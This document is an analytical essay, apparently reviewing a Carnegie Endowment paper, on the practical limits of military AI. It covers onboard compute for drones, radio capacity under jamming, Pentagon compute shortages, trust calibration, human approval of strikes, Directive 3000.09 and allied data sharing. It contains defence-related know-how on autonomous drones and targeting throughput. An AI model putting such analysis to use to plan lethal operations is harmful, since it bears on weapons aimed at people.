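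A model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up 4 gigabytes if engineers compress each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte. A chip that reads 100 gigabytes a second can read the whole model 25 times a second. Since it must do so once for each token, it can generate at most 25 tokens a second.

Nvidia's Jetson modules are small computers for robots and drones, and Steckler notes that they have been found in both Russian and Ukrainian drones. The table applies the formula to Nvidia's specifications for a cheap module and for the much larger Thor, released in 2025.

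| | Jetson Orin Nano Super | Jetson Thor (T5000) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 8 gigabytes | 128 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 102 gigabytes a second | 273 gigabytes a second |
| Power | 7 to 25 watts | 40 to 130 watts |
| Model with 8 billion parameters | Up to about 25 tokens a second | Up to about 68 tokens a second |
| Model with 1 trillion parameters | Does not fit | Does not fit |

The leading American laboratories do not publish the size of their best models, but Kimi K2, an open Chinese model from 2025 with about 1 trillion parameters, is a rough guide. At 4 bits each, its parameters take up 500 gigabytes, nearly four times the Thor's memory. Speed is less of a problem, because Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each token. If the Thor had enough memory, it could generate about 17 tokens a second. A full rack of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips has more than enough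 memory, but it draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling.

At 25 tokens a second, a small model can write a 100-word report in about five seconds. If it reasons for 2,000 tokens before deciding, it takes 80 seconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 1.6 kilometres. Software can sometimes exceed the speed limit set by memory bandwidth by guessing several tokens at once and then checking them, though chips also tend to fall short of their rated bandwidth.

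Moving the model to a data centre doesn't remove this wait. *α³-Bench* (2026) tested language models as drone controllers, and the fastest spent about 10.6 seconds generating text per test episode. Two versions of GPT-5 took 19 and 26 seconds, and larger reasoning models took longer. These models are now old, and an episode may contain several decisions, so the figures are a poor guide to the delay before one decision today, but they suggest that generating text can take far longer than sending a message.

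For a small attack drone, the battery is less of an obstacle to onboard AI than the price of the computer. Suppose the drone needs 500 watts to fly and carries 150 watt-hours of energy, enough for 18 minutes. A 25-watt computer would cut the flight to about 17 minutes and a 130-watt computer to about 14, not counting the effect of the added weight of the computer and its cooling. The Thor module launched at about $3,000, more than three times the price of most expendable drones in Ukraine.

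### What a smaller model gives up

Drones mostly use AI to recognise objects, which takes much less computing than processing language. Steckler reports that the best object detectors for devices in the field perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. He appears to have taken this figure from an earlier edition of a review of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors. The September 2026 edition, *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025), gives preliminary scores of 42.3 for the smallest model in the newest generation and 60.4 for the largest at the same image size, also a gap of 30%.

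The score measures how well a detector finds and outlines everyday objects in a standard set of photographs, so a 30% difference in score does not mean that a drone misses 30% more tanks. The difference is also between two separate models. Moving a detector onto a drone does not by itself cut its accuracy by 30%, and a drone with a better chip can carry a better detector. The largest model took 2.32 milliseconds per image on a powerful workstation card. Video at 25 frames a second allows 40 milliseconds per frame, so a chip 17 times slower could keep up.

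Small detectors are improving, but so are large ones. By their developer's figures, the smallest YOLO model of 2023 scored 37.3, which is 31% below the largest model's 53.9. That gap has hardly changed, even though the smallest model has improved by five points. Whether the small model is good enough to find a vehicle under a net matters more to a drone crew than how far it trails the large one.

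Compression does more damage to models that reason. *Agentic AI Meets Edge Computing in Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026) warns that the usual methods of shrinking language models often weaken their reasoning and grasp of context, which makes missions less likely to succeed. It favours sharing the work between drones and nearby servers, but the drones then need a radio link again.

### What fits through a jammed radio

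In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out the most data that a noisy channel can carry without errors:

$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

Here *C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* is the width of the radio channel in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the signal's strength divided by the noise's. Suppose a drone uses a channel 5 megahertz wide and its signal is 15 times as strong as the noise. The channel can carry at most 20 megabits a second. If a jammer makes the noise 100 times as strong, the limit falls to about 1 megabit a second.

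One high-definition drone video takes about 10 megabits a second, according to a Carnegie Mellon study that Kaluderovic (2026) cites in *The coming compute war in Ukraine*. An 80-word text report takes about 4,000 bits. The table also includes SINCGARS, a radio the US Army has used for decades, and the uplink of a Starlink satellite terminal.

| Link | Capacity per second | HD videos | Text reports per second |
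|---|---|---|---|
| Radio channel without jamming | 20 megabits | 2 | 5,000 |
| Same channel with 100 times the noise | 1 megabit | 0 | About 250 |
| Same channel with 10,000 times the noise | 11 kilobits | 0 | 2 or 3 |
| SINCGARS without jamming | 16 kilobits | 0 | 4 |
| Starlink uplink | 10 to 30 megabits | 1 to 3 | 2,500 to 7,500 |

Real links carry less because encryption and repeated messages use some of the capacity. Crews can also send lower-quality video, and Steckler says some in Ukraine already reduce their image resolution to avoid detection. Even so, text gets through jamming that would make video impossible.

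To send text instead of video, a drone needs an onboard model that can interpret its camera footage. If the model mistakes a tractor for a tank, the commander receives a clear report of a tank and has no picture to check it against. Sending a 50-kilobyte photograph is a reasonable compromise. It would take 0.4 seconds at 1 megabit a second, but about 37 seconds under the heaviest jamming in the table.

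Many crews in Ukraine avoid radio by connecting the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, and it works where hills or the curve of the earth would block a radio signal. It also carries full-quality video, so a larger model could run on a computer beside the pilot. But the drone has to carry the spool and cannot fly further than the cable reaches. A Ukrainian fibre-optic drone, the Shrike 10 Fiber, won the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. The judges also scored ease of use and speed of production, so the cable was only part of the reason it won.

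Other drones use simple AI, which doesn't need to be able to reason, to finish their flights without a radio link. Kaluderovic describes Ukrainian interceptors with an optical module that costs less than a smartphone. Once the module has locked on to a Russian drone, the interceptor switches off its radio and steers itself into the target. Attack drones with similar modules are much more likely to reach their targets. The modules take over if jamming cuts the link to the pilot.

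### Ukraine's mix of cloud and forward computing

Ukraine runs AI in Western clouds, in data centres at home, on computers near the front and on chips aboard its drones. By mid-2022 it had moved more than ten petabytes of government, university and private data to Western cloud companies, out of reach of Russian missiles. According to Defence Matters, the head of the Ukrainian telecoms company Kyivstar said the military was the country's largest user of AI.

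This arrangement depends heavily on Starlink. Its satellites are hard to jam, but Russian forces can jam the terminals on the ground. Kaluderovic imagines an attack by 800 drones and ground vehicles in which jamming cuts the link to the cloud after 18 minutes, and the machines keep following their old instructions while the Russian guns move away. Steckler writes that Ukraine's computing is already under strain, but he cites Kaluderovic's article, which is mostly a warning about what will happen as more drones become autonomous. The evidence of a serious computing shortage today is therefore weak.

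She wants Ukraine to put more rugged servers with its brigades and battalions. One server site might cost $2 million, or $5 million with protection, backup power and cooling. She suggests a site could coordinate 500 drones and vehicles. At $5 million, the site would cost $10,000 per drone or vehicle, at least ten times the price of a typical expendable drone. The site would be worth the money if it survived long enough to direct many successive batches of drones, or if it made each batch far more effective.

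Building more data centres in Ukraine is difficult because Russian strikes have destroyed about nine gigawatts of the country's generating capacity, roughly half of what it had before the war. Data centres abroad may not be safe either. In March 2026, DefenseScoop reported that drones had hit three Amazon Web Services facilities, probably the first publicly confirmed combat strikes on large data centres run by an American company.

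### The Pentagon's own shortage

The US military has far more computing power than Ukraine but has also struggled to meet demand. During the 38-day air campaign against Iran in 2026, use of the Maven Smart System reached about 20 billion tokens in one day, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Peak daily use had risen by 4,425%, to about 45 times its earlier level. A heavy civilian user might use 250,000 tokens a day, so the peak was equivalent to about 80,000 heavy users.

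Typical use was much lower. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, used 894 million tokens a day, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. Other measures of Maven's use rose by 38% on unclassified networks and 89% on classified ones from one month to the next. Demand for computing, like demand for ammunition, can jump when fighting starts, so a military that buys enough for an average day may run short during combat.

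Stanley called computing power a bottleneck and said his biggest fear was whether the Pentagon could keep up with demand. He did not say that a shortage had delayed any strikes, and American forces hit 13,000 targets in the campaign. But demand is likely to keep growing. By September, the Pentagon was extending Maven to logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

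In May 2026 the US Army's chief information officer announced unlimited AI tokens, but by mid-June the Army had used up its shared pool and brought back limits. An unnamed employee quoted in TechRadar's *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* said the Army had apparently used a year's supply for one service. A commentary in Washington Technology (2026) argued that this resulted from successful adoption and should not be dismissed as a budgeting error. Still, it was mainly a shortage of tokens the Army had paid for, which is easier to fix than a shortage of chips.

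American spy agencies lack chips. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the government had asked Congress for $9 billion, partly for data centres that can power and cool Grace Blackwell chips, and was moving another $800 million to get computing sooner. To work around the shortage, the White House chief of staff let the National Security Agency keep using an advanced Anthropic model despite the Pentagon's ban on the company.

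New data centres will take longer. The Army has chosen companies to build them at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah under 50-year leases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026). The Pentagon has requested $4.2 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure". Congress had not approved the money by August, and such projects take years even when officials waive the usual rules, according to Steckler's paper for the Carnegie Endowment.

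### Which limits are receding

Memory and computing speed are the limits most likely to ease. Chips are getting faster and small models more capable, so a drone of a given price should be able to do more each year. Some of the improvement in chips comes from drawing more power, though. The Thor has 2.7 times the memory bandwidth of the Orin Nano but can draw about five times as much power.

Designers can also use the large model less often. *Selective Agentic Recovery for UAV Autonomy with a Persistent Mission Runtime* (2026) describes a drone that flies itself and queries a remote model only when it gets stuck. Software on the drone checks the model's response before acting on it. In 400 simulated runs, this raised the success rate in hard or ambiguous cases from 5% to 95%. A simpler system that used fixed rules to decide when to query the model did slightly better but made more calls. In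 war, a drone may get stuck because of jamming, which would also prevent it from reaching the remote model.

Better software cannot remove physical limits. Shannon's formula caps how much data a noisy channel can carry, however clever the model is, although troops can cope with a jammed channel by using directional antennas, moving closer or sending less. Any radio transmission can give away a position. Distance also adds delay, since light in a fibre-optic cable takes at least an eighth of a second to travel from Virginia to Taiwan and back. Kaluderovic argues that a data centre in Virginia therefore cannot command a swarm in the Pacific at machine speed. That delay is too long for steering a drone around a tree, but it hardly matters when choosing which target to attack next.

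A model that fits on the available hardware may still not work with a unit's other systems. *Agentic AI and the Pentagon's Integration Challenge*, a War on the Rocks podcast (Brown, Kandasamy and colleagues, 2026), discusses getting AI agents to run on military networks and in everyday work as a bigger challenge than building smart models. The guests run companies that sell such technology, so they have an interest in this view, but it is supported by the Army's earlier trouble with a target detector that did not suit its unit's chips.

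Large platforms avoid many of these limits. Steckler thinks the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet designed to fly alongside fighters, will probably soon have enough computing and sensors for capable autonomy. A destroyer's generators produce several megawatts, so a 120-kilowatt rack would use a few percent of their output. The crew would still need to cool the rack and protect it from shock and salt, and jamming could still cut the ship off from other forces. Steckler expects the US military to end up with many cheap drones under human control and far fewer large autonomous ones.

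## Doctrine, training, trust and human approval

Even when a system runs well on the hardware at the front, troops may leave it behind or make poor use of it. The US Army spent more than a decade pairing Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones, and for much of that time it reported considerably better results than it achieved.

### The Apache and the Shadow

Early results were promising. During a deployment to Iraq in 2006, an Army aviation brigade teamed drones from Task Force ODIN with Apache helicopters from the 82nd Airborne Division. A.T. Ball, who commanded the brigade, said the Apaches succeeded in 80% of missions alone and in up to 95% with the drones. Ball was judging his own unit, but an Apache pilot who took part also felt he was seeing "the future of warfare".

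ODIN's drones could watch an area continuously and relay radio messages beyond the line of sight, which helicopters couldn't do. Commanders chose aircraft to suit each mission, and the unit kept changing its hardware and software.

In 2014 the Army began putting Apache helicopters and Shadow drones under one command, with the much narrower aim of temporarily replacing the OH-58 scout helicopter, which it was retiring. The Army chose the Shadow because it already knew the drone and because the manufacturer had designed it so that an Apache pilot could take control. The Shadow would find and mark targets while the Apache stayed behind cover. An officer in the first squadron to deploy this way wanted drone operators to acquire a "gun pilot mentality".

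The two aircraft were a poor match. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some of the wind and rain that Apaches could handle. Its controls were badly integrated into the cockpit, so busy pilots had to turn away from their own sensors to deal with technical problems. Infantry brigades had used the Shadow for surveillance for years. Jim Lollar, a former operator, told Steckler that those brigades saw it as a "valued asset", while aviation units saw it as "just a liability". This suggests that much of the trouble came from the Shadow's new role alongside Apaches, although the drone was also becoming obsolete.

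Squadrons started leaving their Shadow drones behind when they went to war. One company commander explained that his unit already had more reliable and more lethal surveillance aircraft in the country. Yet the Army kept the programme until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing. The Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing its end.

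Steckler blames a culture that promotes people who persist and report success, and a lack of ways for junior leaders to raise concerns. A squadron could truthfully report that it had trained its crews and flown its hours without mentioning that it wouldn't take the drone into combat. Steckler knows first-hand from his service how the pairing worked in one squadron, but he has less direct knowledge of why the Army's leaders kept it going.

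The Army's first mistake was to fit the drone into an old way of fighting, in which the helicopter came first and the drone assisted it. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who then ran the Army's aviation centre, argued against buying many more drones because "you start taking away from manned platforms". The Army's second mistake was to persist after its own crews had given up. Ordering units to embrace new technology is the obvious remedy for the first mistake, but it can make the second worse, because units under orders to use a drone will report that they are using it.

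Sending units equipment without guidance on how to use it doesn't work. According to Steckler, the Replicator drones arrived with no new doctrine or organisation, so units had to work out for themselves what the drones were for.

### When to believe the machine

Trust in AI needs to be calibrated, meaning that people rely on a tool as much as its accuracy warrants. Automation bias is relying on it too much, and algorithm aversion is relying on it too little.

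Suppose a crew identifies aircraft correctly 80% of the time and its software does so 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and the two kinds of error are equally costly, the software will be right in 69% of their disagreements:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69$$

The crew should therefore follow the software whenever they disagree with it, even though it will be wrong in about three of every ten disagreements. Crews who remember those errors may stop trusting software that is more accurate than they are. But if jamming cuts the software's accuracy to 70%, it will be right in only 37% of disagreements, and the crew should overrule it. To know how far to trust the software, the crew must be able to tell whether jamming is affecting it.

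In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested whether future officers are better at this than civilians. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile from their wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each picture, and some of the features were hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomised whether the advice was correct.

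The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who did the same task in 2022. The figures in the two rows on AI advice are shares of the easier rounds.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was correct | 44.4% | 45.1% |
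| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to be misled by the AI. After the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI, wrong AI advice still misled cadets less often, about 8% of the time compared with 18% for the public. Cadets also considered how well tested the adviser was, while the public hardly did. This is the best sign that the cadets were calibrating their trust and not just resisting advice.

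The figures of about 45% probably exaggerate how averse people are to good AI advice. Kahn and colleagues take them as evidence that cadets are as averse to it as everyone else. The measure is meant to cover advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start, when a cadet who was already right had nothing to change. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about four-ninths of them, which makes roughly 524 rounds, and the analysis covers 516, nearly all of them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about trusting AI too little, though it is still reasonable evidence about trusting it too much.

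The experiment also can't establish that West Point's training made the difference, because the cadets volunteered, were more often male than the public and took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were students looking at pictures, so the results may not apply to officers under fire. The experiment also did not test the other form of automation bias, in which people miss a danger because the machine gave no warning.

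Better AI may make it harder for people to judge how much to trust it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. People who rarely see a tool fail get little practice at catching its mistakes. Too little trust can also be deadly. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

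During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship captain postponed an AI update. Steckler attributes the decision to missing doctrine and training. It may still have been sensible, because the crew knew the old software and a fault in the new version could have led to the loss of the ship. It is hard to say which mistake, if any, the captain made, because Steckler's source does not seem to have told him what the update did or how well it had performed in trials. Either way, the captain's doubts should have been settled before the ship sailed, by letting the crew practise with the new version and see where it failed.

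### Training time and careers

Training takes time even for people who want the new equipment. US Army operators of larger drones train for at least a year before they fly real missions, and need much longer to become aircraft commanders. Training for small drones is shorter. The Army's Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course, launched in 2025, lasts three weeks, and the Marine Corps has six courses that each last two to fifteen days.

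Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that pilots of small attack drones need roughly three months to become minimally effective. Short American courses may therefore produce people who can fly a drone but can't yet fight with one. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 at over thirty centres. To match that, the US Army's three-week course, which runs six times a year, would need more than 8,000 students in each class. The Army doesn't need so many pilots in peacetime, and graduates can teach others in their units, but it would have to expand training very quickly in a large war.

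Even experienced pilots need time to switch equipment. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16 fighters, and top Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, but Ukraine needed several more months before it could use them consistently, and it lost aircraft to pilot error during that time.

More autonomy should reduce the skill needed to fly each drone. It would also let a military use many more drones, which would take more people to maintain them, plan their missions and fix their software. The US Army has created career paths for AI officers and robotics technicians. But Steckler expects the graduate-level requirements to leave the Army with too few AI officers, and the Army won't assign the technicians below brigade level. A company whose drones stop working after an update would have to ask for help from its brigade headquarters,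 which is responsible for several thousand troops.

Career prospects also discourage soldiers from working with drones and AI. Army drone operators are enlisted soldiers who earn less than helicopter pilots and still do the menial chores of their rank. Graduates of the Army's AI scholar programme have had worse promotion prospects than the Army as a whole, so an ambitious officer could reasonably conclude that learning about AI is a risk. The Army also has a programme to bring in civilian experts directly as officers, but the general in charge of its reserves called it a "disaster" in 2023.

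The Pentagon has started to respond. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's June memorandum promises a reserve of leading AI experts from outside government. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone work under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that its planners had until 4 December to direct the services on career fields for robotics. The services can create a job title quickly, but an officer who joins one of these fields in 2027 will probably not learn for several years whether it leads to promotion.

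### Human approval as a rate limit

A trained crew with a trusted system may still have to wait for permission to fire. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. The difference came largely from the rules of engagement, so leaders could shorten or lengthen such waits with or without AI.

Suppose a staff needs 60 minutes to find and check a target, and AI cuts this to one minute. If clearance takes another five minutes, the total falls from 65 minutes to 6, nearly eleven times faster. If clearance takes an hour, the total falls from 120 minutes to 61, only about twice as fast. In the second case, a target that moves every half hour would escape even if the AI found it instantly, because clearance alone takes an hour.

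Human approval limits the speed of each strike more than the number of strikes, because several officers can review targets at once. If officers spent five minutes on each of the 5,000 targets a day reported for Maven, the reviews would take about 417 hours, or the work of 52 officers on eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could find that many people, but they would have to be qualified to make the decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that judgment is becoming more valuable, and here that means finding enough officers who have it. A headquarters might be tempted to cut each review to thirty seconds, which would require only about five officers but make the approval close to meaningless.

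Waiting for human approval is a much more serious constraint in defence against fast missiles or large swarms, when there may be only seconds to respond. American rules already let aircrews return fire in self-defence without the usual clearance. Nobody has settled whether an uncrewed machine can act in self-defence, since losing it would kill no one.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on these questions is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

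The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons mainly requires a demanding review, though many people believe it requires a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), a Pentagon official said that under the directive an operator had always been in the loop. But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the policy neither required this nor banned autonomous weapons. The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A big enough change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings triggers both reviews again. A supplier with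 a much better model every few months could therefore spend a lot of time waiting for approvals.

American forces keep more control than the directive requires. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still had to approve each attack, and a better model would not have removed the wait for approval.

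The definitions can also cause hesitation. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm against a specific tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one, whether that would make them autonomous weapons, and who would be responsible if they hit something else. A cautious commander would probably call them back, so a clearer rule might speed up some attacks without removing any human control.

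Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the memorandum also required annual reviews, the policy's first fixed schedule. No one seems to have publicly reported a new version by early December, although the Pentagon could have issued one quietly. Congress is moving towards tighter control. The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment, but it doesn't define that term either. The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

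Some of the delay is worth keeping. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then close their bases or airspace, and an enemy could try to provoke an accident to make that happen. Losing an airfield would outweigh saving a few minutes on each strike. Steckler adds that letting machines make lethal decisions could make it easier to start a war and harder to stop one from escalating. He accepts full autonomy for tasks such as shooting down a missile headed for a city, but wants a human to weigh likely harm to civilians.

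Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 revision, worries less about the new one because he expects the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he wants Congress to put human responsibility for the use of force into law. Delay is valuable only if the person approving a strike can learn something during it, so five minutes spent checking a recent photograph may protect civilians better than an hour spent waiting for a signature. An officer with no time to question the data probably would not have prevented the American strike on a school at Minab in Iran, which reportedly resulted from outdated information.

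### The case against reorganising too early

Rebuilding the force around AI at once can go wrong, even if old habits waste new tools. The Army moved its Shadow drones into aviation squadrons because the idea had worked in Iraq, but with an older type of drone in a different role. It then lived with the consequences for a decade. The "Pentomic" divisions of the 1950s were a larger mistake of the same kind.

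Forecasts about AI are an unreliable basis for deciding how many people a force needs. For years, developers have promised swarms in which one person controls many drones. In January 2026, the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes autonomous drones, called the state of swarming "overstated", and every uncrewed system in Ukraine still needed at least one pilot. An army that had cut its drone pilots in 2024 because it expected swarms would have had far too few pilots. Procedures can also become outdated quickly. If a headquarters builds large teams to check for the errors this year's model makes, next year's model may make fewer errors or different ones.

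Steckler replies that waiting is dangerous too, since a major war may not leave time to rewrite doctrine and retrain. Starting with changes that are easy to reverse is the best answer to both worries. For example, the 25th Infantry Division has a 13-person Lightning Lab that builds and tests its own drones. Other divisions can copy the ideas that work, and the Army loses little on those that fail.

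Autonomous Warfare Command is a much bigger bet. The memo that Vincent obtained calls for the command to be partly operational by 1 October 2027, and allows Hegseth to delegate existing powers to it if Congress doesn't pass new ones. Cheap drones with human pilots have already changed the fighting in Ukraine, which is good evidence for reorganising around them, but there is much less evidence for reorganising around autonomous swarms. The command would be safer planning for about one pilot per drone and reducing that number only after exercises show that fewer pilots are enough.

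### Telling real use from reported use

A commander who wants to know whether troops really use a system should start with what they do when they have a choice. If crews fly a drone at home but leave it behind when they deploy, that choice shows their low opinion of it. Similarly, a staff may enter data into the official software but make its plan in an old spreadsheet. Counts of accounts, logins or tokens won't reveal this, because they include use by people who open the tool once a week just to satisfy an order.

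Switching the tool off for a day during an exercise is an easy way to test how much the staff rely on it. If their plans are still on time and just as good, the tool wasn't contributing much. If they can't produce a plan at all, they depend on it more than is safe.

Records of how often people overrule the tool are also useful if someone later checks who was right. A staff that accepts every recommendation is probably not reading them, while one that rejects nearly all of them gets little use from the tool. Well-calibrated users accept its advice more often on tasks it does well than on tasks it does badly.

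The commander should also count the complaints. New equipment always has faults, so a year of reports with no complaints means that bad news is not getting through. Steckler recommends letting people report failing systems anonymously. It would also help to talk to the operators without their superiors present and ask whether they would take the system to war if nobody were checking.

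## Sharing AI and data with allies

The United States and its allies usually expect to fight together, so some of the sensors and weapons that an AI tool could use will belong to another country. A tool that works well within each country's forces can still fail in joint operations. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Erik Lin-Greenberg (2020) expects AI to strain alliances in two ways. Joint operations will become harder to run, because only some members will have good AI and all of them guard their data. Governments will also have less time to settle their disagreements, because AI speeds up the fighting.

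### From a Dutch drone to a Finnish rocket battery

Suppose NATO is at war in northern Europe. A Dutch drone photographs an enemy radar truck that will drive off in 30 minutes, and the only weapon in range is a Finnish rocket battery. The table shows how the detection gets from the drone to the battery.

| Step | What the two countries must have agreed | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch software reports a radar and its coordinates | Data formats | Finnish software cannot read the report |
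| A Dutch officer releases the report | Classification and release | The image carries a "Dutch only" or "not for targeting" label |
| The report travels to a Finnish headquarters | Network access | No approved link joins the two secret networks |
| Finnish staff check the image with their own copy of the detection model | Export licences | The model is American, and its licence does not cover Finland |
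| They decide whether to believe the result | Acceptance of one another's tests | Finland has not seen the trial results and sends its own drone to look |
| A Finnish commander orders the strike | Rules of engagement | Finnish rules require a second source |

If each of these six steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the detection would get through all six only 74% of the time. Staff can work around some failures. For example, a Dutch officer could telephone the coordinates to a Finnish colleague, but that would not work for hundreds of targets a day.

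Allies can share the location of a single target more easily than the data that trains a model. Lin-Greenberg explains that they often protect their sources by sharing only finished intelligence, such as a briefing that gives a radar's position but not the sensor that found it. That is enough for one strike, but training a shared detector takes large amounts of raw images and signals, which can expose the strengths and weaknesses of a country's sensors. Governments also worry about how an ally will use the data. Lin-Greenberg notes that Turkey may have used intelligence shared for the campaign against Islamic State to attack Kurdish forces in Syria. Allies will therefore probably find it easier to exchange the results of AI than to build it together.

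Allies could save a lot of work by accepting one another's tests. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes at least 299 trials, so 32 countries that each ran their own would need 9,568 in total. Finland would still have good reason to run some trials itself if it were relying on Dutch tests that didn't include snow or thick forest.

Allies' rules of engagement depend partly on public opinion. In a survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 72% of Germans and 74% of South Koreans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans. Both countries host large American forces, and their governments could object to the use of such weapons from their territory. The survey predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may have changed opinion in Germany. Allies can agree on some rules before a crisis, as NATO has done with its standing arrangements for intercepting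 aircraft near its borders.

### Counting the agreements

If every pair of countries makes its own arrangement, a coalition of *n* members needs

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

of them. Three members need 3, five need 10, and NATO's 32 need 496. A 33rd member would add 32 more. With one common standard, each country has to adopt it only once, and a new member adds one adoption.

The difficulty is getting all 32 members to accept the same standard. If each had a 98% chance of accepting it and decided independently, the chance of all accepting would be only 52%. Real governments influence one another, and a standard can be useful even if some members reject it. If 30 members adopted it, it would cover 435 of the 496 pairs of members.

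The figure of 496 overstates the work in one respect, because many pairs of members will never need to pass targets to each other. But it is based on only one arrangement per pair, and the Dutch and the Finns needed six kinds of agreement.

If the United States served as the hub, its 31 arrangements with other members would still leave 465 pairs of members without an arrangement between them. GAO's April 2025 audit of CJADC2, *Defense Command and Control*, gives an example from the Pacific. The United States may have data-sharing agreements with both Australia and Japan, but American officials cannot put the two countries on the same network unless Australia and Japan have also agreed to share data with each other.

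NATO writes common standards but has "neither the capacity nor mandate" to monitor whether members adopt them or to enforce compliance, according to Herzog and Kunertova's *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2024). Its 2021 AI strategy depends entirely on national governments to implement it.

### CJADC2 and AUKUS

In 2023, the Pentagon added "Combined" to the name of CJADC2, its plan for connecting sensors, commanders and weapons, to stress the role of allies. GAO's auditors found that the plan lacked a framework and that overly restrictive classification significantly hindered sharing. Officials they interviewed did not know of anyone working on the classification problem, and the plan's leaders said it was outside their authority. The Pentagon also has little or no influence over which data standards its allies choose.

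According to the same audit, US Central Command reported that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting tools from one of the Pentagon's data-sharing experiments. But that gain came inside an American command, so it doesn't show that allies can pass targets to one another any faster.

DoD OIG's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025), a report by the Pentagon's inspector general, explains why so many separate networks exist. Traditional security protects the network's boundary, so the Pentagon builds a separate network for each group of countries that may see the same information. The planned replacement protects each piece of data with a label stating who may open it, which would let many countries share one network. But in July 2025, the Pentagon was still exchanging secrets through multiple bilateral networks. It had no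 standard for these labels on networks it shares with allies, and the new approach did not comply with its existing sharing policies. It agreed to write a labelling standard and had already approved a common way to assess the risks.

AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, should be one of the easiest cases because it has only three members, and they have shared intelligence for decades. In a trial in England in April 2023, they used a group of drones to find and track military vehicles, exchanged AI models between countries and retrained them in flight. They later announced plans to put common algorithms on their P-8 patrol aircraft so each country could process data from the others' sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. Since September 2024, the United States has also let many military technologies move between the three countries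 without individual licences, with a list of exceptions.

Even so, officials told GAO that a database critical to cooperation among the three was labeled NOFORN, which bars all foreigners from seeing it. Such labels can be hard to change even when officials agree that sharing would help the United States. The drone trial is therefore good evidence that the engineering can work among close allies, but not that their officials will release the data.

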